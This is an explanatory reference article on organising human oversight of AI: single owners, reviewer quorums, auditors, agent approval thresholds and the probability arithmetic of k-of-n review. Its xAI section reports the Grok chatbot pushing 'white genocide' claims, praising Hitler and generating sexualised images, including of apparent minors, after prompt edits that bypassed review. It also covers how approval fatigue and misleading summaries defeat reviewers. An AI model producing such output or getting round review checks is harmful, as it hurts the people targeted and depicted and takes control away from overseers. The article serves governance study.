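# Can a single owner and a reviewer quorum oversee an AI system?

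## What an owner, a reviewer quorum and an auditor do

Human oversight of an AI system means watching how the system behaves and stepping in when it threatens to cause harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation has to set this up deliberately by assigning people to the work, training them and giving them a place in its structure. Some laws now require oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. One common way to organise the work is to name one person who owns the system's safety controls and a small group who must approve changes to them.

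Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, to answer complaints and issue refunds. The agent's safety layer is the set of controls that limit what the model does: a written instruction never to give out personal data, a filter that scans outgoing messages, a permission that caps refunds at 200 euros, and a monitor that records every action and raises an alarm when refunds surge. One manager owns the layer. Three colleagues review proposed changes to it, and a change takes effect once two of them approve. An outside firm inspects the whole set-up once a year.

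The manager is the single owner, the person or office with final authority over the safety layer. The colleagues act as a reviewer quorum, which means that a change or an action needs approval from at least k of n named reviewers, in this case two of three. None of them has a veto, the power to block a decision alone, though each would if all three had to approve. The outside firm counts as an independent auditor if it checks whether the controls exist and work, and does not answer to the people who run them. Some AI companies also host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Being an auditor or an embedded evaluator does not by itself give anyone the authority to change or halt anything.

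### Four separate powers

To say that the manager "controls" the agent is to run together at least four powers.

- Configuring the layer changes the rule for every future case, as when the manager raises the refund cap from 200 euros to 2,000.
- Overriding it leaves the rule in place and sets it aside once, as when the manager lets a single refund of 900 euros through. A decision to go ahead against the reviewers' refusal is an override too.
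- Stopping the system takes the agent out of service.
- Appointing and removing reviewers decides who will vote on the next change.

The two-of-three rule at this company applies only to configuring. If the manager can override the cap alone, forty overrides in a month loosen it about as surely as editing the permission would, without a reviewer vote. The power to appoint reviewers reaches even further, because a manager who can replace any reviewer who keeps refusing can eventually get two approvals.

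European law already makes one of these distinctions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines the text of Article 14, which lists the ability to disregard or reverse a system's output separately from the ability to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The words "safe state" matter because stopping a system can cause harm in some settings. In air traffic control, one of four fields in which Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework, a controller who switches off a faulty prediction tool still has the same traffic to guide, with less help. Stopping a refund agent only annoys some customers, so the company using it could reasonably let any one reviewer stop the agent while still requiring two approvals to loosen its limits.

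An emergency override needs no prior approval, because waiting for it would be dangerous. Normally the system logs the override and somebody reviews it afterwards. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar control called "audited override". The organisation decides in advance which roles may use it and under what conditions, such as a threat to human life, and each use leaves an audit record.

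### Control and oversight

People use these powers at different times, and the timing separates "control" from "oversight", which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for technical and managerial measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, where it detects failures, repairs their effects and gives people reasons to prevent the next one. Roughly, people who exercise oversight check and correct how control is working.

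Under this scheme, the refund cap is a control, and so are the agent's instructions. Manheim and Homewood count a system prompt, the standing text an operator places before every conversation, as a control that acts in advance. If a user reaches the model by a route with a different prompt, they class the result as circumvention of a control rather than the lack of one. The auditor's yearly inspection is plainly oversight. The quorum is harder to place because the reviewers vote before a change takes effect, but they judge a policy rather than an individual refund, which makes their vote a preventive kind of oversight. Manheim and Homewood add that preventive oversight always needs a control to act through. Two reviewers can stop a change by refusing it only if the software then blocks it.

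Where the line falls also depends on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end, which can be described either as a machine process overseen by a person or as a single system that includes the person. They leave the choice to management but want the organisation to document how it supervises the system and for what purpose. Many other writers, including Gaube and colleagues, use "human oversight" for both jobs.

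### The case for one owner

The argument for a single owner is mostly about who answers when something goes wrong. Kausar (2026), an adviser to regulated financial institutions, reports in *AI Governance Roles* that senior leaders most often name a committee when Kausar asks them who owns a given AI system. Kausar thinks this is a mistake because many people can be responsible for a system, including the data scientist who builds a model and the team that tests it, but only one named person can be accountable for it. In Kausar's example, six functions, from data to legal, each do their part on a lending model, and a credit committee approves the result. Nobody has the job of asking whether the testing covered the groups of borrowers to whom the committee is now allowing the model to lend.

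A single owner can also decide quickly. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommended at least seven committees and other oversight structures for AI. If several of these bodies meet monthly or quarterly and each can object, even a modest project waits for months, and one objection can end it. The essay also argues that reviews become less careful, because members of each body assume that another has looked closely, so everyone approves and no one scrutinises. Nobody on these committees has both the authority and the incentive to say yes. The essay allows that a hospital or a bank might want this friction, provided it chooses it deliberately.

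Both pieces are opinion, generalising from consulting and review work without measuring anything, but they have some support elsewhere. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for a hypothetical hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse even with only two formally designated overseers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives a similar warning in its framework for AI agents, saying that several actors take part in different stages of an agent's life and accountability spreads out among them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* dates the framework's launch to 22 January 2026.

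An owner may lack the authority that the title implies, though. Gaube and colleagues point to cases in which blame for a failure moves from the designers or the organisation to an individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. Kausar accepts part of this and says that naming an owner achieves little unless the governance role is senior enough to compel every department that works with the model. Kausar's scheme also has only one owner at a time. Accountability passes from the business sponsor to the head of data governance, then to the head of model risk and onwards as the system moves from idea to retirement. Kausar says failures typically occur in these handovers, so a company that follows the advice still has to watch them.

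### The case for a quorum

A quorum is meant to limit what one person can do alone. NIST recommends dual authorization, also known as two-person control, to reduce the risk from insiders. Under this control, a sensitive command runs only when two authorised people approve it. NIST's catalogue goes further for changes to a system. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces its text, which asks that two qualified people approve and implement the change, that both have the skill to tell whether it has been carried out correctly, and that both remain accountable for it. Under this model, having two approvers therefore does not dilute accountability.

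The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, rests on the principle that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one person acting alone. An agency where one person fills every role must compensate, for instance with more auditing. Two approvers can still collude, so NIST suggests rotating them to make this harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the danger of waiting for two approvals where public safety needs an immediate response.

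Honest mistakes are harder to guard against. A second reviewer may well catch a figure that the first misread. Manheim and Homewood give two reasons why human review misses a failure. Reviewers may simply be fallible, in which case further review helps, or they may lack the understanding needed to recognise that type of failure, in which case further review by people like them does not. The second situation is one source of shared error, a mistake that several reviewers all make because they rely on the same information, training, tool or superior. If all three reviewers at the refund company read the same summary of a proposed change, written by the manager, one misleading line can produce three approvals. The number of signatures therefore matters less than how independent the reviewers' mistakes are, and the arithmetic of quorums makes this exact.

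These two cases conflict less than their advocates' tone suggests. Kausar grants that regulated institutions spread oversight on purpose, so that no one person has unchecked authority. At the refund company, the manager can be accountable for the layer, propose changes and follow up on delays, while the reviewers' only power is to refuse changes. The committees that Stanford Law School describes go wrong because nobody in them has the job of deciding, a problem that a small quorum with a named proposer avoids. The serious conflict arises when the owner can override a refusal or choose the reviewers.

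### What the auditor adds

An auditor is useful only if the records they inspect are reliable. The NIST catalogue, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, therefore advises that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. At the refund company, this means that the manager who sets the cap should not also keep the monitor's logs, even if the auditor is independent.

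In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how an approval can stay valid on paper while the system's role changes. A provider may update the model, or staff may start to treat a recommendation as the decision, while the risk register still shows the same approved system. Erpenbach proposes checking periodically whether the system still does the job that people approved. IMDA similarly asks for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. A quorum that votes only on proposed changes would miss both a shift in the system's role and a decline in oversight, because nobody proposes either.

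### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from this four conditions that make an individual overseer effective.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace disregards their actions by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see the risk and which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and follow through. Someone may lack it if they are badly short of sleep, or if their job, such as watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns high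 rankings of people of colour meets the other three conditions but does not protect applicants from unfairness. Sterz and colleagues also give the more ordinary case of a recruiter who has to pick the strongest-looking candidates while correcting unfairness in how the system ranks them.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A company that registers a manager as the single owner must also give that manager the power and knowledge that this responsibility requires.

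Two features of the account make it awkward to use when inspecting a company. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility but, for simplicity, set aside the responsibility of a group as such, and a quorum is a group. They also leave competence out of the definition because, they argue, it means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions largely cover. That is reasonable as philosophy, but an inspector can look up training and working hours far more easily than self-control.

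The five conditions below are this reference's synthesis of their account with the security and governance sources above.

1. Power to stop: an overseer can halt the system or block a change, and the halt or refusal takes effect.
2. Information: the overseer sees what the system is doing, and what a proposed change would do, early enough to act.
3. Competence and time: the overseer has the training to understand that information and enough hours and attention to use it.
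4. Independence: the overseer's job and other duties do not depend on the decision going one way, and the reviewers do not all rely on the same source or superior.
5. No unreviewed way round: nobody can change, override or bypass the safety layer without another person examining it, either beforehand or, in an emergency, soon afterwards.

Power to stop is a narrower form of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, limited to the use that matters most when something is going wrong. Information is what they call epistemic access. The test also requires competence and time, which cover factors they treat as influences on their conditions, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure. Independence replaces their condition of fitting intentions, because nobody can inspect intentions but an outsider can find out who appoints and pays whom. It is an imperfect substitute, since an independent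 reviewer can still be lazy or malicious. The same difficulty appears in the AI Act, where Sterz and colleagues find little that corresponds to fitting intentions because the law regulates what people do.

The last condition has no counterpart among Sterz and colleagues' four because it describes the arrangement rather than a person in it. The manager and all three reviewers could meet all four while someone else edits the agent's instructions. Even meeting all five conditions would not guarantee safety. Manheim and Homewood argue that some systems act too fast, or in ways that people understand too poorly, for meaningful supervision.

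We don't know enough about the refund company to tell whether it meets the conditions. Two reviewers can block a change, but perhaps only the manager can switch the agent off, and the manager may be asleep when refunds surge. The reviewers may see the monitor's alarms and logs, or only the manager's summary. They may have a day for each proposal or ten minutes between meetings, and it is unclear whether any of them could predict how a reworded instruction would alter the model's behaviour. All three might report to the manager, who might also have chosen the auditor. The reviewers can also be bypassed, because the two-of-three rule does not cover single overrides or an update from the model's provider that changes the agent's behaviour without changing the safety layer. The rule may not even bind an engineer who has the administrator password and can edit the instructions directly, without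 a vote.

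## Grok's system prompt: a review step that one employee bypassed

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with the leading AI developers, had a review process for changes to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 somebody changed the instructions without going through it, and Grok began to bring up racial violence in South Africa when people asked about baseball. An engineer with the administrator password could do much the same at the refund company. xAI promised to close the gap. Several later controversies, though, followed changes that Musk had asked for, either in public or according to people who worked there, and a review by Musk's own employees offers much less protection against those.

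### How a few lines of text steer a chatbot

Every answer the model gives depends on the system prompt as well as the user's message. A line in the prompt can tell it to refuse certain requests, distrust certain sources or adopt a certain tone. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who points out that editing the prompt changes a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. An edit also reaches all users at once. Grok has tens of millions of them, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, and anyone on X, the social network that Musk also controls, can tag it in a post and get a public reply.

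The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tried to measure the effect. Reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that it could not answer without neutral statistics under the prompt of 16 May 2025, but named the left under the prompt of 6 July. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave answers close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

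The prompt is powerful, but it limits the model less reliably than software does. A refund cap enforced by software holds no matter what the model produces. An instruction in the prompt depends on how the model interprets it, and the person who wrote it may not foresee that interpretation.

### February and May 2025: two changes without approval

In February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, X users found that the system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, said an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had come from OpenAI and, Babuschkin wrote, had not yet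 absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk "was not involved at any point".

VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which a larger update was reviewed but the reviewers missed the line. Both accounts could be true if the employee consulted nobody and the reviewers then approved the larger update without noticing the line. The two failures need different fixes, because a technical block would stop an employee from bypassing the reviewers but would not stop reviewers from overlooking a sentence that protects their own boss.

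The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok repeatedly gave X users replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary history and a wrestling match. Late on 15 May, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and that the change had circumvented its "existing code review process". xAI did not name the employee or say what happened to those involved.

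Musk himself had repeatedly promoted claims about white genocide, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) raised the question of whether xAI was deliberately steering Grok towards his politics. This was speculation, and the article offers no evidence that Musk ordered the edit or knew of it beforehand.

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports the remedies xAI promised. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add "checks and measures to ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

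Only the second of these could have stopped the May edit before it went live. If xAI built software that won't deploy a prompt until another person approves it, that would be the dual authorization NIST recommends, and it would work quite well against an employee acting alone. But xAI did not specify how many people must approve a change or who they are, and it used the word "employees", which leaves open whether Musk needs approval too.

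### July 2025: old instructions and new ones

In June Musk objected to a Grok answer on political violence, accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 or 7 July (accounts differ) xAI added instructions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

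At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made another change, this time to code that feeds the Grok bot on X. Over the next 16 hours, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI switched it off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly pulled in old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use.

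xAI's engineers then tried to find the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and testing what changes. Willison (2025), a programmer who documents language models, reproduces the lines they blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and a third asked it to respond like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, xAI concluded, Grok followed these instructions by adding more. Nothing in the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer reading them quickly could easily have found them harmless.

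Explanations for the antisemitic posts differ. The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation connects them to the new "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI had added deliberately, while xAI blamed old text that had returned by accident. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI is the only source for the ablations. If its account is right, requiring approval for prompt edits would not have helped much, because the edit that caused the posts was to other code.

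Musk's role is clearer here than in the spring. On 12 July he posted that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political swings through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. In another case, Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). These posts show that he took a direct interest in the wording of the safety layer and that changes followed his complaints, but not whether anybody reviewed the changes or whether he edited the live prompt himself.

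### What published prompts let outsiders see

Publishing the prompts put xAI ahead of some larger rivals in prompt transparency. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed system prompts for their most advanced models. Publication also let outsiders track changes to Grok's prompts. Hansen could point to the new line about biased media within a day or so, and Willison (2025) could follow the fixes later that month, including an instruction not to trust what third parties on the web had written about Grok's identity. The Times could compare prompts from different dates because the older versions were available.

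But publication is useful only if xAI posts the prompts it runs. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about political correctness that xAI had blamed for the July posts had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, which would remove one cause of differences between the published prompt and the one in use.

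Some prompts were also missing from the repository. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed its contents as the prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the bot on X, and a feature that explains posts, plus text inserted for outside developers. Grok's companion characters are not on that list. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that The Washington Post obtained the characters' instructions from source code on Grok's website. One character, Ani, was to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and expect the user's undivided adoration.

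Even a complete collection of prompts would not show everything that shapes Grok's answers. By April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that xAI might be using other means, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. This is a reasonable guess. When someone asked for openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The prompts also don't show the filters that scan requests and outputs, or the code that assembles the prompt, which is where xAI said the July fault lay. Readers on GitHub see a change only when xAI posts it, and they can complain about it but have no vote.

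### The image controversy of early 2026

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Late that month users began asking it to undress women in other people's photos. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI's acceptable use policy banned both pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

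This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He said "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results, which the company would fix. He also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

One source with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring," and that at a meeting shortly before the controversy he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around the same time, three senior staff with safety responsibilities announced they were leaving. The Post reported that xAI had rolled back guardrails on sexual material and ignored internal warnings as Musk pressed for more users. Its reporting drew on documents, more than half a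 dozen former employees of X and xAI, and other sources. Two of its sources said xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. Ashley St. Clair, who spoke on the record, told the Post that Musk would show her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for holding defiantly unfashionable opinions, but she was in a custody dispute with him. xAI sent CNN only an automated reply and did not answer the Post's detailed questions. Still, two newsrooms independently reported that Musk wanted looser limits, which fits his public statements about censorship. Neither reported that he ordered anyone to allow sexual images of children or overruled a formal refusal by reviewers.

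Sources told CNN that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly on X, and the Post's sources said the team struggled even to find out whom to contact at xAI. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered it free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X later announced stricter blocks on images of real people in revealing clothing, but the Post found that US users could still make such images in the app.

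### When the person at the top wants the change

An enforced review rule is useful against an employee acting alone, as in May 2025, because the company supports a reviewer who refuses. But Musk, like a manager who picks the reviewers, can replace anyone who refuses him, so he could give the instruction openly, get the approvals and leave a record that shows no violation. Any scheme that puts a sole decision-maker above a two-person rule has this weakness.

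In most companies, a board of directors could restrain such a chief executive. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, and Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, states that shares carrying ten votes each would let Musk elect a majority of the directors after the sale and decide other matters that need shareholder approval. SpaceX also intended to rely on exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. A controlling shareholder in this position has all four of the powers that the refund company's manager might have, and no superior who could take them away.

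Review still has some use at xAI. A chief executive is entitled to decide that a chatbot should be blunter or less deferential to newspapers. Reviewers can still catch badly worded lines with unintended effects, which may have been the problem in July, and they can put objections on record. But they can't hold out against Musk for long, and the pressure that could do so comes from outside the company. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations over the images, and SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters.

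### Review since the merger

Little is publicly known about who must now approve a change to Grok's prompt. According to *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee said in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org at xAI", and a source who had left earlier that year described little to no remaining safety review of the models. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, also reports a former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". These accounts again come from people who left, and they describe the company around the time of the merger. The arrangements may well have changed since. The Post reported that xAI had begun recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal, and in March Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over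 xAI Omissions*.

The public prompts are easier to check. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed that the last update was six months old. Either xAI had left the prompts unchanged for that long, which would be surprising given how often it edited them in July 2025, or it had stopped posting the changes it had promised to let the public review. An outside auditor, the kind described in the voluntary White House accord that Musk signed in September 2026, could find out which by comparing the live prompt with the published one, and could ask who approved each difference.

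## Approval thresholds for AI agents and the arithmetic of quorums

The review that xAI promised covers changes to Grok's instructions, but an AI agent can delete a database or pay out money without any change to the instructions that reviewers approved. Ordinary software controls such actions with credentials, so a program that holds the right password may do anything the password permits. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that this is too permissive for agents, because the person who requested a task, the model that chose the action and the service that carries it out may all be different parties. They want the system to decide separately whether to allow each tool call, and to trace each call to a person who delegated enough authority for it.

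Two proposals from 2026 go further by requiring several approvals before a risky action. Both come from Jun He and Deying Yu, whose earlier system, OpenKedge, makes agents propose actions instead of taking them directly.

### One approval rule, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to shut down a cloud server that looks idle. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, have software turn the request into a fixed record of the exact action, the server's current state, the policies that apply, the risk, and the widest permission that an approval could grant. Every reviewer gets the same record and votes to approve, reject or abstain. The software then applies these tests in order:

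1. If a reviewer who holds a veto has rejected the request, it fails.
2. If the number of rejections has reached the rejection threshold, r, it fails, however many reviewers approved.
3. If the number of approvals has reached the approval threshold, k, it passes.
4. In every other case the request escalates, which means that it goes to someone with more authority or to a stricter review.

The approvals must also come from different kinds of reviewer. He and Yu's prototype has seven reviewers in five classes: two check written policy, two check what else depends on the server, one estimates the risk, one simulates the effect, and one passes the case to a human. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three classes. If a required class has not voted, the request escalates. For specially protected servers, the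 dependency checkers and the human can also veto the action.

The rejection threshold can raise the number of approvals a request needs. For example, a high-risk shutdown needs k = 4 approvals from n = 7 reviewers and, for illustration, r = 2 rejections defeat it. Four approvals, one rejection and two abstentions pass the request, while three approvals, one rejection and three abstentions escalate it. Five approvals and two rejections defeat it, so if all seven reviewers vote, it needs six approvals. In general, when everyone votes, a request needs k or n − r + 1 approvals, whichever is larger. An organisation that announces only its approval threshold may therefore be running a much stricter rule than its staff realise.

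Deadlock is the opposite problem, where neither threshold is reached. If nobody abstains, it can occur only when k + r is at least n + 2. If the refund company had required three approvals to pass a change and two rejections to block it, a vote of two in favour and one against would have left the change undecided. Escalation ends the deadlock but gives whoever receives the case the final say on the changes that divided the reviewers. If that person is the manager who proposed the change, the quorum is a weak check where it matters most. He and Yu treat disagreement as a sign of risk and keep every vote on record, including the objections of reviewers who lost.

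When an action is approved, the software issues the agent a temporary credential for that action on one server. The credential typically lasts five minutes for a destructive action and two minutes for an emergency. In an emergency, the number of approvals may change, but the record, the narrow permission and a review afterwards are still compulsory.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe or adversarial. The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400, whereas a single policy check let 336 through. As they acknowledge, this shows that the software enforces the rules they gave it. The test can't establish that the rules are right, or that anyone would catch a kind of unsafe request the designers had not anticipated.

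### Risk tiers and reapproval

Having seven people review every file an agent edits would be impractical, so risk tiers set how much approval each class of action needs. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes tiers in commercial products. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch when it is on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers.

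Somebody has to decide which tier an action belongs to. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, calculate a score between 0 and 1. They rate how much of the system an action affects, multiplied by the privileges it uses, then how hard it is to reverse, and then how sensitive the data are. The base score is the largest of these, after some scaling, rather than their average. Deleting a company's only backup therefore scores high even though it touches one folder and reveals nothing confidential. Missing information raises the score further:

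$$\text{risk} = 1 - (1 - \text{base})(1 - \text{uncertainty})$$

An action's base score of 0.3 rises to 0.65 if the uncertainty is 0.5. In the experiments, low-scoring actions went to two reviewers, medium-scoring ones to four and high-scoring ones to seven.

A model's own confidence is a less reliable trigger for review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to Britain's prime minister into policy topics. A rule sending every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the setup. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and in some setups the software read them before the model had reached its final answer, but an organisation could easily rely on scores with the same flaws.

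Tiers also encourage people and agents to stay just below a threshold. An agent that may refund 200 euros without approval can pay out 2,000 euros in ten refunds. Surapani and colleagues list cumulative limits on an agent's permitted actions among the main gaps in existing designs.

Approvals also go out of date. Under owner reapproval, the single owner must confirm an approved action again before it runs, either every time, for top-tier actions, or whenever something relevant has changed since the vote. Suppose the refund company's reviewers raise the cap to 2,000 euros while the company recalls a faulty heater. Under a reapproval rule, the cap drops back to 200 when the recall ends unless the manager confirms the higher cap again. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* includes an automatic version of this. Each vote applies only to one exact proposal and one numbered state of the system, so the reviewers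 have to vote again once the state changes.

### What people do with permission prompts

All of this assumes that reviewers read what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users by default before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

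A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same company found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. Part of the difference must be that a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. People also see far fewer plans than approval prompts, and a plan gives them more to consider.

Anthropic measured carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share of these commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

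The testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a real customer database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to justify, because it was replacing the human approver with an automated one. But its rivals see the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named approval fatigue as a central weakness when the US government asked companies about agent security. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries. More encouragingly, Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

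Anthropic introduced its replacement, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. A second language model, used as a classifier, checks each potentially harmful action before it runs. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands it had given the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of them.

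### The arithmetic of k out of n

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves a bad change with probability p. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. A bad change then gets at least k approvals from n reviewers with probability

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly i reviewers approve, and the bracket is the number of ways to choose them. Under the refund company's two-of-three rule with p = 0.2, exactly two reviewers approve with probability 3 × 0.04 × 0.8, or 9.6%, and all three approve with probability 0.8%, for a total of 10.4%. If p is instead the chance that a reviewer approves a good change, which the table takes to be 90%, the same formula gives the chance that a good change passes. The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that "the owner"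 in the fifth row is as fallible and as independent as everyone else.

| Rule | Bad change passes | Good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 2 of 3, one of whom has a veto | 7.2% | 89.1% |
| 2 of 3, and then the owner | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring two of three reviewers to approve roughly halves the risk from bad changes. It also passes more good changes, because one mistaken refusal no longer blocks them. Every other rule in the table increases safety but adds delay. For example, requiring all three approvals lets almost no bad changes through but stops more than a quarter of the good ones.

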